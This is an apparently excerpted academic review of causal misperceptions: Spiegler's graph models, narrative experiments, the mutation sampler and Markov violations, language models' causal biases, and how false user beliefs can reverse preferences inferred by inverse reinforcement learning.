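Ambuehl and colleagues say that the model assumes dogmatism, because the person uses data to estimate the strength of each arrow but never to test whether the arrows are correct. This is how someone who knows all the frequencies can still overlook that dieters are no healthier than anyone else. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) describes the resulting belief as the end point of Bayesian learning within a fixed graph, an instance of Berk's result that a learner with a misspecified model settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth among those the model allows. In Dora's case,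 the divergence between her fitted beliefs and the real frequencies is 0.13, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

Spiegler's working paper offers a more forgiving interpretation, in which people have incomplete records. Dora may have read one study of diets and blood markers and another of blood markers and health, but never seen diet and health recorded for the same people. If she uses each study to fill in what the other is missing, she arrives at the beliefs that the chain implies. People probably learn much of what they know about medicine in this piecemeal way.

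A false model can also persist because of how people act on it. If the marker is exact, the perceived effect of the diet never drops below 25 points. If Dora thinks a diet is worth the trouble whenever it adds at least 20, she and everyone like her will diet. They will then see almost nobody who doesn't diet, so they will have little chance of noticing that non-dieters do equally well.

With the less reliable marker, people's behaviour settles in between. Suppose the diet is worth the trouble only if it adds at least 15 points. It seems to add about 32 when few people diet, so more of them start, but almost nothing when nearly everyone diets, so people give up. The two tendencies balance when about two thirds of people diet, because the diet then seems to add exactly 15 points. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that looks best to people given the beliefs that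 the behaviour itself produces.

Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014, final version 2016) extends this idea to misspecified models of every kind, not just causal graphs. In their equilibrium, each person does what seems best to them, and their beliefs fit the data generated by their own actions as closely as their model allows. People can therefore stay wrong about things they observe constantly, whereas in the older self-confirming equilibrium they can be wrong only about the results of actions that nobody takes. Dora, for example, expects 2/3 of dieters to be healthy, although only half of the dieters around her are.

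People may also fail to collect the evidence that would correct them. Ambuehl and colleagues cite Schwartzstein's theoretical result that someone who starts out ignoring a variable may never discover that it matters, and may grow more confident in the variables they do track. Hanna and colleagues observed this among seaweed farmers.

Acting on a false model can weaken the mistaken beliefs it produces. In a theory of populism by Levy and colleagues, one party leaves some relevant variables out of its model. While its opponents govern, this omission makes the party overestimate the effects of the policies it does believe in, and its supporters turn out in large numbers. Once the party takes office and tries those policies, the results gradually lower its estimates, and it loses power again. The party never adds the missing variables, so the cycle repeats.

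### Narratives that compete

In these models, people have one fixed graph. In *A Model of Competing Narratives*, Eliaz and Spiegler let people choose between graphs and assume that they choose the one that predicts the better future when fitted to the data. A narrative here is a causal graph that links a policy to its consequences through other selected variables.

Ambuehl and colleagues explain the theory with a debate about face masks. One narrative correctly holds that masks reduce infections, and the other that they do nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the infection rate falls linearly from 40 percent when nobody wears a mask to 10 percent when everyone does, and that the nuisance of wearing one is as bad as a 6-point higher risk of infection. Under the true narrative, people expect a 10 percent risk plus the nuisance, which together are as bad as a 16 percent risk. Under the false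 one, they expect the current infection rate with no nuisance. The false narrative is therefore more attractive when everyone wears masks and the rate is 10 percent, but less attractive when nobody does and the rate is 40 percent. The two are equally attractive at an infection rate of 16 percent, which occurs when 80 percent of people wear masks. The other fifth continue to believe the false narrative because widespread mask wearing keeps the infection rate low.

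*False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (2022) applies similar ideas to a society of several groups, where a shared false narrative can hold a coalition together. For example, a coalition might believe the economy is good because some minority is excluded from power, when the real cause is government policy. If people choose causal graphs partly because they predict good outcomes, people who share an interest will make errors in the same direction.

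### Do people believe causal stories about data?

In *Causal Narratives*, Charles and Kendall (2025) tested whether a causal story changes what people conclude from data they can see in full. Participants studied a small table whose three columns showed a choice (blue or green), a symbol, and an outcome (on or off). They then chose how often to play blue. They earned more when the outcome was on, and paid a cost that rose as they moved away from playing blue half the time.

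In the main table, the choice had no effect. The outcome was on in half of the blue rows and half of the green rows, so the best policy was to choose blue half the time. One symbol appeared only when the choice was blue and the outcome was on. A "chain" narrative was based on this true pattern and recommended choosing blue more often. A "collider" narrative, in which the choice and the symbol each influence the outcome separately, was based on another true pattern in the same table and recommended choosing green more often.

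The factorisation formula makes opposite predictions for the two stories. Under the chain story, blue appears to turn the outcome on 2/3 of the time and green 1/3, the same numbers as Dora's. Under the collider story, blue appears to turn it on 25 percent of the time and green at least 37.5 percent. Participants' choices moved in the predicted directions, even when Charles and Kendall made the correlations noisier or harder to see. In another table, green really was better, turning the outcome on 2/3 of the time against 1/3 for blue, but the chain story still led many people to play blue more than half the time.

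Even without a story, about half of the initial choices leaned towards blue, as the chain predicts. When other participants wrote advice for future players, roughly half of their messages described a causal relationship that didn't exist. About 15 percent closely matched the chain, and very few matched the collider. The people who wrote chain stories did worse themselves and misled those who read them. For anyone pooling judgments, this is evidence that false graphs aren't evenly distributed, and that one kind of mistake is more common than its opposite.

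Participants also gave weight to more than one graph. People who saw both stories chose policies between those chosen by people who saw only one, and in a follow-up 92 percent gave some probability to both. A person who puts probability q on Dora's chain and the rest on the true graph would report an effect of q/3, so if q is 1/2, the diet would seem to add 17 points. Musolff and Zimmermann found that people do not average this way when it takes effort. In their experiment, people who had to work out for themselves the outcomes under each of two models used only the more likely model, although they still acknowledged that the other might be true.

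One weakness of the narratives as a test is that each ended with an instruction, such as to choose blue more often. Ambuehl and colleagues note that in the 2022 version of the study by Kendall and Charles, the instruction alone had similar effects. Charles and Kendall use their tables without correlations to argue that participants were not just trying to please the experimenters. The messages of advice avoid the problem because nobody had told their writers what to conclude. The stakes were also low, since the worst possible choices cost a participant in the main sample 33 cents.

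### Do people reject stories that the data contradict?

Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, reached a more favourable view of people's abilities. In each round, two advisers recommended different investments. Each adviser had a causal model of four variables, described in ordinary language and with a diagram, and in most rounds one of the two models was correct. Participants could open any of 18 charts without being told which were relevant. Each chart showed the correlation between two of the variables, either overall or with a third held fixed.

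Three fifths of the participants consistently rejected the false model by checking correlations that it implied. Another fifth noticed a contradiction only if it appeared in an overall correlation, and half of them noticed it only if the model included a direct effect between the two variables. The last fifth did not use the data consistently. Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, changed nothing. Ambuehl and Thysen attribute the failures to limited motivation, but Ambuehl and colleagues, in a later review, attribute them to limited ability, which better fits the lack of improvement with higher stakes.

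By these figures, about 70 percent of people would reject Dora's graph if someone gave them the charts. Her chain implies a correlation between diet and health, but the data contain none. Because the claimed effect is indirect, only people who check just the direct effects, or check nothing, would miss the discrepancy. The experiment can't be used to estimate how many people would reject the wrong graph for the cold remedy, because Ambuehl and Thysen deliberately left out pairs of models that observed correlations can't distinguish.

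The charts probably helped a lot. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment by Lagnado and Sloman in which participants watched 50 trials of a three-variable system one at a time and then picked its graph from five options. They did no better than chance. When participants in a study by Coenen and colleagues could intervene on the variables themselves, they chose the right graph from two options 87 percent of the time. Everyday experience of colds and diets is more like the 50 trials than the charts. Participants in Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment were also judging strangers' models of meaningless counters, and people may be less willing to test a belief they have held for years.

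The results give little support to the idea that people pick the most promising narrative. Only about a fifth of participants ever chose by comparing the payoffs the models predicted, and most of these guarded against the worst case. When Ambuehl and Thysen withheld the data, two thirds chose cautiously and one third followed the model that predicted the higher payoff. That share fell to a tenth when the screen showed what each choice would pay under either model, apparently because many of them had misread the payoffs. In their earlier experiment, reported in *Choosing Between Causal Interpretations* (2024), about 15 percent followed the model with the higher predicted payoff. However, Angrisani and colleagues found that Eliaz and Spiegler's theory fits how Americans' beliefs about protective behaviour changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, although such field data can't exclude other explanations.

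### Theories or fragments

Spiegler's model treats a person's causal beliefs as one graph from which all their answers follow. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether ordinary people's beliefs are organised that way, and have mostly used physics as the test case. Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981) asked students to draw the path of a pendulum's ball after someone cuts the string. Many drew it wrong, and their errors fell into a few recurring types. McCloskey later argued that people hold a naive theory in which a moving object carries an internal force that gradually runs out. Andrea diSessa argued that people have many small intuitions rather than a theory of this kind, such as that more effort brings more result or that motion dies away, and that the details of a problem determine which intuition comes to mind.

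The two views predict different errors. If Clara has a theory that warmth cures colds, the theory also determines how she will answer new questions. If she has fragments, she may believe both that warmth helps and that stuffy rooms make people ill, and her opinion of a heated bedroom with the windows shut will depend on the wording of the question. Her errors would then be more like Boris's, which are unrelated to each other, and a model that gave her a single graph would make confident predictions that were often wrong.

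Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs are organised. In experiments by Kemp and colleagues that the review describes, people learned that some objects fell into two groups with different effects on a machine. They then needed very little evidence to assign a new object to one of the groups. Clara does much the same with a new measure. People also repair their theories. When Ng and colleagues showed participants a medicine that made no difference to recovery, participants spontaneously supposed that the untreated patients had stronger immune systems or milder illness. This extra variable reconciled their belief in the medicine with the equal recovery rates. Such a repair is coherent, but it means contradictory data may lead people to add to a false graph instead of dropping it.

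Other evidence suggests people assemble their causal graphs piece by piece. Fernbach and Sloman found that when intervening on one variable activates several others, people tend to infer a direct arrow from the first variable to each of the others. For example, if x causes y and y causes z, they often add a false arrow from x to z. People also overestimate how well they understand the mechanisms they describe, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

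Surveys of causal beliefs are hard to interpret. In *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, Andre and colleagues turned explanations of inflation written by more than 8,000 American households and 100 experts into causal graphs, and found the households' graphs coarser than the experts'. Ambuehl and colleagues report that two people coding the same answer produced identical graphs 51 percent of the time. When one coder's graph contained an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21 percent of the time. The respondents may have had no definite graph in mind, or the coders may have been unable to recover it from a few sentences.

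Ambuehl and Huang (2025) ran the most direct test of the single-graph model, in an experiment the review summarises. Participants spent 100 rounds with a system like Dora's, then estimated the effect of each variable on the others, sometimes with a third variable held fixed. Only the chain can make the diet seem helpful in such a system, but anyone who believes the chain should also say that the diet makes no difference if something else keeps the marker normal. Participants' answers violated this restriction.

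The model still fails if it allows people to be uncertain about which graph is correct. In Dora's data, a graph with no direct arrow from diet to health implies an effect of zero when the marker is held at normal. A graph with that arrow implies either zero or −50 points, depending on whether the marker is also a cause of health. Any weighted average of these effects is zero or negative, so a person who says that the diet would still help cannot be averaging over graphs fitted to the true frequencies. Ambuehl and Huang tested restrictions that any mixture of graphs must satisfy, and rejected these as well.

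Yet participants' answers were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture of graphs than random answers would have been. When the experimenters altered the system, choices also changed in the directions that Spiegler's model predicts, but by much less. This suggests using a false graph as a good first approximation of a person's errors, while allowing for answers that don't follow from it. Under a model without that allowance, a single inconsistent answer would prove that the person has some other graph.

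Asking people to draw their causal graph may reveal little about the graph they use. Participants' drawings in this experiment predicted neither their choices nor their numerical answers, although the numerical answers did predict their choices. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) shows how to identify a person's graph from their choices alone.

Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, registered a larger test with 1,080 participants and scheduled data collection to end on 1 September 2026. Their analysis plan includes systems in which the action works through the chain, with numbers matched to those of systems in which the action does nothing. People who interpret both kinds of system through the chain should behave the same way in both, so a clear difference in behaviour would count against the idea that they fit a false chain to what they see.

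## Reasoning errors when the causal graph is right

People also make reasoning errors when their causal graph is correct, unlike the decision-makers in Spiegler's models, who calculate correctly from a false graph. Psychologists study these errors by teaching people a small causal graph and asking them for probabilities.

In a typical experiment, university students learn about an economy in which low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. They read a short explanation of each link, and in some experiments they must pass a quiz on the graph before continuing. They then answer questions on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how likely a small trade deficit is when interest rates are low and savings are normal. The experimenters vary which values go together (low rates for some students, high rates for others), so that students' own beliefs about economics should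 cancel out.

### Two causes of a sore throat

Suppose that a virus and dry air are independent causes of a sore throat, and that each is present for half of all people. Each produces a sore throat with probability 1/2, and other causes do so with probability 1/3. Then 24 typical people look like this:

| Causes present | People | People with a sore throat |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 2 |
| Virus only | 6 | 4 |
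| Dry air only | 6 | 4 |
| Both | 6 | 5 |

Of the 15 people with sore throats, 9 have the virus, or 60 percent. If you learn that someone with a sore throat has been breathing dry air, the chance that they have the virus falls to 5 in 9, or 56 percent. If you learn that their air is not dry, it rises to 4 in 6, or 67 percent. When an effect has occurred, finding one of its causes makes the other causes less likely, which is called explaining away.

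If you know nothing about the person's throat, the probability that they have the virus is 50 percent whether or not the air is dry. This follows from the Markov condition, because neither cause affects the other and they have no common cause. A Markov violation is a judgment that treats two variables as related when the graph implies they are independent. People taught a graph like this one tend to think that one cause makes the other more likely. They also explain away too little, and sometimes not at all.

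Markov violations occur with other graphs too. In the true graph of the cold remedy, remedy ← severity → recovery, someone who knows how severe a cold is should ignore the remedy when predicting recovery. But people taught graphs of this shape tend to think that the presence of one effect makes the other more likely even when they know whether the common cause is present. They make a similar mistake with chains.

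### The mutation sampler

In *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, Davis and Rehder (2020) propose that people answer these questions by imagining specific cases and counting them. Their model is called the mutation sampler because each new case is made by changing, or "mutating", one variable of the previous one.

The person starts from a case in which the variables are all present or all absent. If all the causes promote their effects, these two cases are consistent with every arrow, so they come to mind easily. The person then considers changing one randomly chosen variable. If the new case is at least as probable as the current one, they move to it. If it is less probable, they move with a probability equal to the new case's probability divided by the current one's, and otherwise count the current case again.

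For example, a reasoner might start by imagining a person with the virus, dry air and a sore throat, which describes 5 of the 24 people. Removing the dry air leaves a case that matches 4 of the 24, so the reasoner accepts this change 80 percent of the time. Removing the sore throat instead leaves a case that matches only 1 of the 24, so the reasoner accepts that change 20 percent of the time. Statisticians call this procedure the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each step requires only the ratio of two probabilities, so it is easier than working out the whole table.

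If someone imagined thousands of cases, their counts would match the true frequencies, but with only a dozen or so, they count the starting cases and their neighbours too often. In both starting cases, all the variables have the same value, so the variables seem more closely related than they are. The table gives the model's average estimates of the chance of a virus, calculated from the expected number of visits to each case.

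| What the person knows | Correct answer | 32 cases | 12 cases | 4 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air not dry | 50% | 48% | 44% | 33% |
| Dry air | 50% | 51% | 54% | 63% |
| Sore throat, air not dry | 67% | 66% | 66% | 63% |
| Sore throat | 60% | 61% | 62% | 68% |
| Sore throat, dry air | 56% | 57% | 60% | 71% |

With 12 cases, the model produces a Markov violation of 10 points, and explaining away is about half as strong as it should be. With 4 cases, the direction of explaining away reverses.

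The same process can make a useless treatment seem to work. Suppose someone knows the true graph and recovery rates for the cold remedy, and a coin flip now decides who takes it. The chance of recovery is then 60 percent with or without the remedy. The person first imagines either a patient who took the remedy, had a mild cold and recovered, or one who skipped it, had a severe cold and stayed ill. After 12 imagined cases, the remedy will seem to raise the chance of recovery by about 10 percentage points on average.

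Davis and Rehder argue that these starting points are sensible for someone with limited time because they are often among the most probable cases. But in their simulations of 360,000 random graphs, a sampler that took eight samples did better from these starting points than from random ones only about 55 percent of the time.

### How well the sampler fits

Davis and Rehder fitted the sampler to data from earlier experiments and compared it with exact calculation from the graph. In both models, they adjusted the strengths of the causes to fit each person's answers. For 690 people who had answered probability questions, the sampler fitted better in all 19 experimental conditions, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Another 1,044 people had judged whether objects belonged to categories whose features caused one another, and the sampler fitted their judgments better in 21 of 25 conditions.

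The sampler also accounts for errors about interventions. Waldmann and Hagmayer told participants that a doctor had raised or lowered the level of a substance in a patient's body. Participants mostly understood that the doctor's action cut the substance off from its usual causes. But they still thought that a second substance was somewhat more likely to be present when the doctor had raised the first, although the graph implied no effect. Exact calculation can't reproduce this result, whatever the strengths of the causes. (Some participants may have doubted that the doctor had complete control, which would make their answers more reasonable.)

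In a more direct test, Davis and Rehder asked 120 students to distribute 50 pennies among the eight possible combinations of three variables to show how often each would occur. As the sampler predicts, students who had learned about two causes of one effect put more pennies on the all-present and all-absent combinations than exact calculation implies. Among students who had learned about one cause with two effects, exact calculation fitted better once the comparison penalised the sampler's extra parameter, but the students' distributions still violated the Markov condition.

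Versions of the sampler that started from random cases, or that could change several variables at once, fitted less well overall. But Gibbs sampling, a related algorithm, fitted the probability and category judgments about equally well when it had the same starting points and changed one variable at a time. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a short search from a biased start than for this particular algorithm.

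The evidence that people stop too soon is weaker. If they do, hurrying them should increase their errors, but Rehder found in an earlier experiment that a deadline had no effect on Markov violations. Davis and Rehder suggest that the deadline may not have been tight enough.

### Why answers vary

The sampler also predicts that a person will give different answers to the same question, because they imagine new cases each time. But *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments* (Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen, 2023) shows that the original model mispredicts the pattern of this variation.

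In one example, a cause has two effects, each of which occurs 75 percent of the time when the cause is present and 25 percent of the time when it is absent. The task is to judge how likely one effect is when the cause is present and the other effect is absent. The sampler can give an answer other than 0, 50 or 100 percent only if it visits both cases that fit this description, one with the effect in question and one without it. With 12 samples, it visits both only 18 percent of the time. In 39 percent of attempts it defaults to 50 percent, in 33 percent it answers 100 percent, and in 9 percent it answers 0 percent. People often answer 50 percent too, but they rarely answer 0 or 100.

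The Bayesian Mutation Sampler corrects this by giving people a prior expectation about the answer. Among the imagined cases that match the question, let n₁ be the number in which the queried variable is present and n₀ the number in which it is absent. The judgment is then

(n₁ + β) / (n₁ + n₀ + 2β)

The parameter β sets the strength of the prior, and β = 0 gives the original model. If someone imagines one relevant case and the effect is present in it, the original model predicts a judgment of 100 percent, while the new model with β = 1 predicts 67 percent.

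This prior acts like an anchor at 50 percent with a weight of 2β/(n₁ + n₀ + 2β). If β is 1, the weight is 0.5 when the person has imagined two relevant cases and 0.2 when they have imagined eight. People's answers should therefore be closest to 50 percent when they are asked about unusual combinations, because few relevant cases come to mind. As with other anchors whose weight varies, comparing two answers won't always cancel the pull toward 50 percent.

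Kolvoort and colleagues fitted both models to the answers of 43 people, who had each made 243 judgments about three graphs. The typical error in predicting the average answers was 2.7 points with the prior and 7.5 without it. The new model also reproduced most of the spread of the answers, although it predicted too few answers of exactly 50 when people had no information.

The median number of samples in these fits was about 45, compared with an average of about 13 in Davis and Rehder's fits to probability questions. With that many samples, the starting case has much less influence, so the model's predictions depend more on the prior. People with longer deadlines did not reliably take more samples, which again casts some doubt on the idea that limited time causes the errors.

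If either version of the sampler is right, collecting more answers would remove only part of the error, because the two possible starting cases stay the same across attempts even though the cases a person imagines vary.

### When the violations disappear

The sampler's explanation depends on people having an obvious place to start. Rehder tested this in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) with a graph in which X causes A and B, which both affect Z. For 56 of the 112 students, every cause promoted its effects. For the other 56, either A or B prevented Z instead.

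If one of the four arrows is preventive, X makes Z more likely by one route and less likely by the other. No case is consistent with all four arrows, so the sampler has no natural starting point. If people start from a random case instead, the Markov violations should disappear.

The key questions were about A and B, which are independent given X when Z is unknown. When all the arrows were positive, students rated A about 9.6 points more likely when B was present than when it was absent, and vice versa. With one preventive arrow, the average violation of independence was about 2.5 points and not statistically significant. Each version of the preventive graph had only about 28 students, so there could still be a small violation, but the difference between the conditions was clear.

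An earlier study by Rehder found that violations can also change direction. If a cause promotes one effect and prevents another, then in the consistent cases one effect is present and the other absent. People who learned such a graph judged each effect less likely when the other was present, even though they knew whether the cause was present.

### A rational reasoner who doubts the graph

People might also violate the Markov condition because they don't fully believe what the experimenter tells them. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*, model someone who thinks the graph is probably right but the variables may be unrelated, in which case every combination of their values is equally likely.

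In the best fit, the doubter starts with a 59 percent probability that the experimenter's graph is right. In the example of a cause with two effects, seeing the cause and one effect both present raises that probability to 68 percent, because this is more likely if the graph is right. Seeing the cause without that effect lowers it to 42 percent. The other effect has a 75 percent chance if the graph is right and a 50 percent chance if it isn't, so the doubter's best estimate is 67 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second. Someone certain of the graph should answer 75 percent in both cases. The doubter's answers violate the Markov condition for that graph, but they follow correctly from the doubter's beliefs.

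Marchant and colleagues tested the doubting model on the same 43 people's judgments. With one parameter for the whole group, it reduced the typical error in predicting average answers from 11.5 points to 5.2, and it fitted 40 of the 43 individuals better than exact calculation from the graph. The Bayesian Mutation Sampler's error was smaller, but its fit used separate parameters for each person, graph and deadline, so the two errors are not directly comparable. The doubting model underestimated the size of the violations when the cause was present. It also predicted weak explaining away, whereas these participants judged one cause more likely when the other was present.

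Both accounts can explain why violations change direction. If a cause is supposed to prevent an effect and the effect occurs anyway, someone who doubts the graph will trust it less and consider the cause's other effects less likely.

Rehder's 2025 experiment is harder to explain by assuming that people doubt the graph. The critical questions did not mention Z, so people who doubt the graph should give the same estimate of A from X and B whether A promotes or prevents Z. Marchant and colleagues' model therefore predicts equal violations in both conditions, unless the preventive arrow changes how much people trust the graph. The difference between conditions favours the explanation that people imagine too few cases, but they could also doubt the graph.

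### Description and experience

The errors also depend on how people learn about a causal system. Davis and Rehder report an experiment by Rehder and Waldmann in which some participants read a description of the graph, some saw data generated from it, and some got both. The errors were smaller when people had both than when they had only the description, and vanished when they had only the data.

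Either explanation could account for this. People who have seen real cases can start from one they remember instead of an artificial one in which every variable agrees, and people who doubted the graph have reason to trust it if the data fit it. People who saw only data may also have answered from remembered frequencies without using a graph at all.

Experience does not correct all causal errors. In the experiments on illusions of causality, people saw dozens or hundreds of patients and still overrated a useless drug. Data seem to help people respect the independence of variables in a small system, but judging the strength of one cause is a different task.

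### Language models on the same questions

Anyone who uses a language model in place of human judges needs to know whether it makes the same errors. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked more than 20 language models 11 questions about two causes of one effect and compared their answers with those of 48 students from Rehder and Waldmann's experiment.

Unlike the students, most of the models treated the two causes as independent when they had no information about the effect, as the graph requires. Most models also explained away much more than the students, whose estimate of how likely one cause was fell by only about 10 points when the other cause was present instead of absent. Irrelevant text in the prompt made Markov violations more common in the models, though still rarer than in people. Asking the models to reason step by step made many of them more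 consistent.

The questions did not say how strong the causes were, so they had no single correct numerical answer. Dettki and colleagues found that most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient and gave little weight to unstated causes, while the students gave unstated causes more weight. The correct amount of explaining away depends on these assumptions. Suppose each cause is present half the time and always produces the effect, and nothing else causes it. Once the effect has occurred, the probability of one cause should be 50 points lower if the other is known to be present than if it is known to be absent. In the sore throat example, which has weaker causes and a background rate, the correct difference is only 11 points.

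So part of the gap between models and people may come from different assumptions rather than worse reasoning. Those assumptions don't explain the students' Markov violations, because the causes are independent whatever their strengths. Davis and Rehder had also fitted these students' answers with adjustable strengths and found that explaining away was still too weak on average. But exact calculation was the better fit for most of the 48 students individually, so a minority of them may account for much of the error.

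The comparison probably overstates human error, since these students had only a description of the graph. It also covers only one graph shape, and some of the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current. Still, a researcher who tested a preference-learning method on simulated raters of this kind could conclude that the method works without ever exposing it to a common human error.

### Predictable answers that fit no graph

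A learner that assumes people reason exactly from their causal graphs will misinterpret these judgments. If someone rates the probability of the virus at 54 percent when the air is dry and 44 percent when it isn't, the learner will infer that they believe the virus and dry air are linked in some way. But the sampler gives the same ratings from a graph with no such link.

Under the sampler, a person who imagines making the air drier will think the virus more likely, and a person who imagines catching the virus will think dry air more likely. Adding an arrow from dry air to the virus to the person's graph could explain only the first judgment, and adding the reverse arrow could explain only the second. The graph can't contain both arrows because causal graphs have no cycles. This may be one reason no mixture of graphs could fit the answers of Ambuehl and Huang's participants.

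A model of a user's causal judgments therefore has to represent both the causal graph and how the user gets from it to an answer. For the sampler, that means representing the starting cases, how many cases the person imagines, and the pull towards 50 percent. For a doubter, it means representing how much the person trusts the graph. These features vary between people. Davis and Rehder cite one study in which a substantial minority of participants ignored the direction of the arrows, and another in which people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking made more causal reasoning errors.

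The model must also include how the user learned about each option. Suppose a user compares two useless remedies, one known only from a description and the other from data. The described remedy may seem to add 10 points while the other seems to add none. A learner that assumes the user is Boltzmann-rational would then treat this gap as a difference in the remedies' effects, although it comes from how the user learned about them.

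## Inferring a user's false causal beliefs from behaviour

An assistant that infers what someone wants from their actions has to consider both the person's goals and what they expect those actions to do (their internal dynamics). Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, assume that these expectations are correct. If they are wrong, such a method can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

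### A preference inferred backwards

Suppose a user can take action A or action B, and each leads to outcome X or outcome Y. Action A yields X 20 percent of the time and otherwise Y, while B yields X 80 percent of the time. The user wants X, which is worth 1 to them, and Y is worth 0. But they have the two actions the wrong way round, so they think A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.2. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, then

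P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (0.8 − 0.2))) ≈ 0.95

The learner knows the true percentages and assumes that the user does too. Let g be how much more the user values X than Y. Since A really makes X 60 points less likely, the learner's model gives

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(5 × 0.6 × g))

This equals 0.95 only if g = −1, so the learner infers that the user wants Y as strongly as they actually want X. Its model fits the choices perfectly, so more data of the same kind would only increase its confidence in this error.

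Left alone, the user gets X 23 percent of the time. An assistant that took over and always chose A would reduce this only slightly, to 20 percent. But if the assistant later discovered an action that always yields Y, it would choose that action every time, and the user would never get X again. A reversed reward does the most harm in new situations, which are the usual reason for inferring a reward instead of copying the person's behaviour.

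The same calculation works for any false belief about two actions and two outcomes. The user's choices depend on β × preference × believed effect, and the learner explains them as β × inferred preference × true effect. Setting these equal gives

inferred preference = true preference × (believed effect / true effect)

If the user gets the direction of the effect right but its size wrong, the learner misjudges only how strongly the user cares. If the user gets the direction wrong, the learner infers the reverse of their actual preference. If the true effect is zero, no preference between the outcomes can explain the user's choices, and the learner has to find some other motive.

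Dora is an example of this last case. She thinks that a diet improves her health by making a blood marker normal. The diet has no effect on her health, but it raises the chance of a normal marker by 50 percentage points. A learner that uses the true causal graph could explain her dieting by inferring that she values a normal marker for its own sake. She believes that the diet raises her chance of good health by 33 percentage points, so if good health is worth 1 to her, the learner would assign the marker a value of 2/3. An assistant that uses this inferred reward might recommend a pill that corrects the marker but leaves her health unchanged.

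### Modelling beliefs and goals together

An obvious remedy is to treat the user's beliefs as unknown too. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person by their preferences, their beliefs, how noisy their choices are, and whether they give in to temptation. Their program calculates how probable the observed actions are under each combination, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the combinations.

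In one example from Evans and colleagues, a woman takes an unnecessarily long route to a vegetarian cafe. She may be avoiding a donut shop on the shorter route. Or, if a nearby noodle shop is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. A learner that assumes she knew would rule out this second explanation. When Evans and colleagues showed such walks to people, they too explained them by false beliefs and temptation instead of random error. The false belief in this example is about whether a shop is open, but a learner can account for false beliefs about what an action does in the same way.

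In the example with actions A and B, suppose the user wants either X or Y and has either correct or reversed beliefs. A user who wants X and has reversed beliefs will choose A 95 percent of the time, and so will a user who wants Y and has correct beliefs. If the learner observes choices at this rate, it can soon rule out the other two combinations, but it can never tell these two apart from choices alone. If it initially treats the goals as equally likely and assigns a 10 percent probability to reversed beliefs, it will end up assigning a 90 percent probability to the user wanting Y.

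The answer changes if the learner starts with information about people's goals. Suppose X is recovering from an illness and Y is staying ill, and the learner assumes that 99 percent of people want to recover. The odds are then 0.99 × 0.1 to 0.01 × 0.9, or 11 to 1, that the user wants to recover and is mistaken about the treatments. Joint inference can therefore correct the reversal, but in this example the correction comes entirely from the learner's prior assumptions.

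Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) make one of these assumptions adjustable in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method estimates a person's reward and internal dynamics together, with a prior that sets how accurate the person's beliefs probably are. They found that the resulting policy performs robustly when the prior favours highly accurate beliefs. But that prior is dangerous when the user is mistaken. If it gave reversed beliefs a probability of only 1 in 1,000, the learner's odds in the illness example would be 10 to 1 that the user wanted to stay ill.

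The same problem arises when people rate behaviour instead of acting themselves. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can get stuck on slippery hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give the robot a low rating for sensibly avoiding the living room. A learner would then conclude that the owner doesn't want the other rooms cleaned so thoroughly, or wants something else. Gong and Zhang's method assumes that raters imagine how the robot should behave, given their own goals and their beliefs about the robot, and rate it by how closely its behaviour matches.

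They tested the method on simulated raters who, for example, thought that a robot's "up" command moved it down, and on real people whose beliefs about a coffee-fetching robot they influenced by changing its appearance. Their method recovered the true preferences, while methods that assumed correct beliefs could learn completely opposite ones. (*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies a related case, in which people judge an AI system by what they believe it did.)

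### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first have the learner observe the user pursuing known goals. If an experimenter asks the user to produce X and they choose A 95 percent of the time, only their beliefs can explain that choice. With β = 5, they must think that A makes X about 60 percentage points more likely. When the user later chooses A while pursuing their own goal, the learner can infer that they want X.

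Most tasks involve a sequence of actions, so the method has to consider what the user expects to happen later as well. It uses a version of the Boltzmann-rational model with three equations:

Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] over the next states s′ that the user expects

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / exp(V(s))

Here, s is the current situation, R is the reward, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Q(s, a) is the value the user sees in taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value they see in being in situation s. The scale of the rewards replaces β.

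Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning computes the expected next states from the real dynamics and searches for R, whereas Reddy and colleagues' inverse soft Q-learning takes R as given and searches for the dynamics that the user expects. It adjusts these dynamics, along with a separate Q for each task, to make the observed actions as probable as possible, while penalising any difference between the two sides of the first equation. Without this penalty, the fitted Q could reproduce the actions without following from any belief about their effects. A record of what happened after each action can't replace this search, because it contains the real results and not the ones the user expected.

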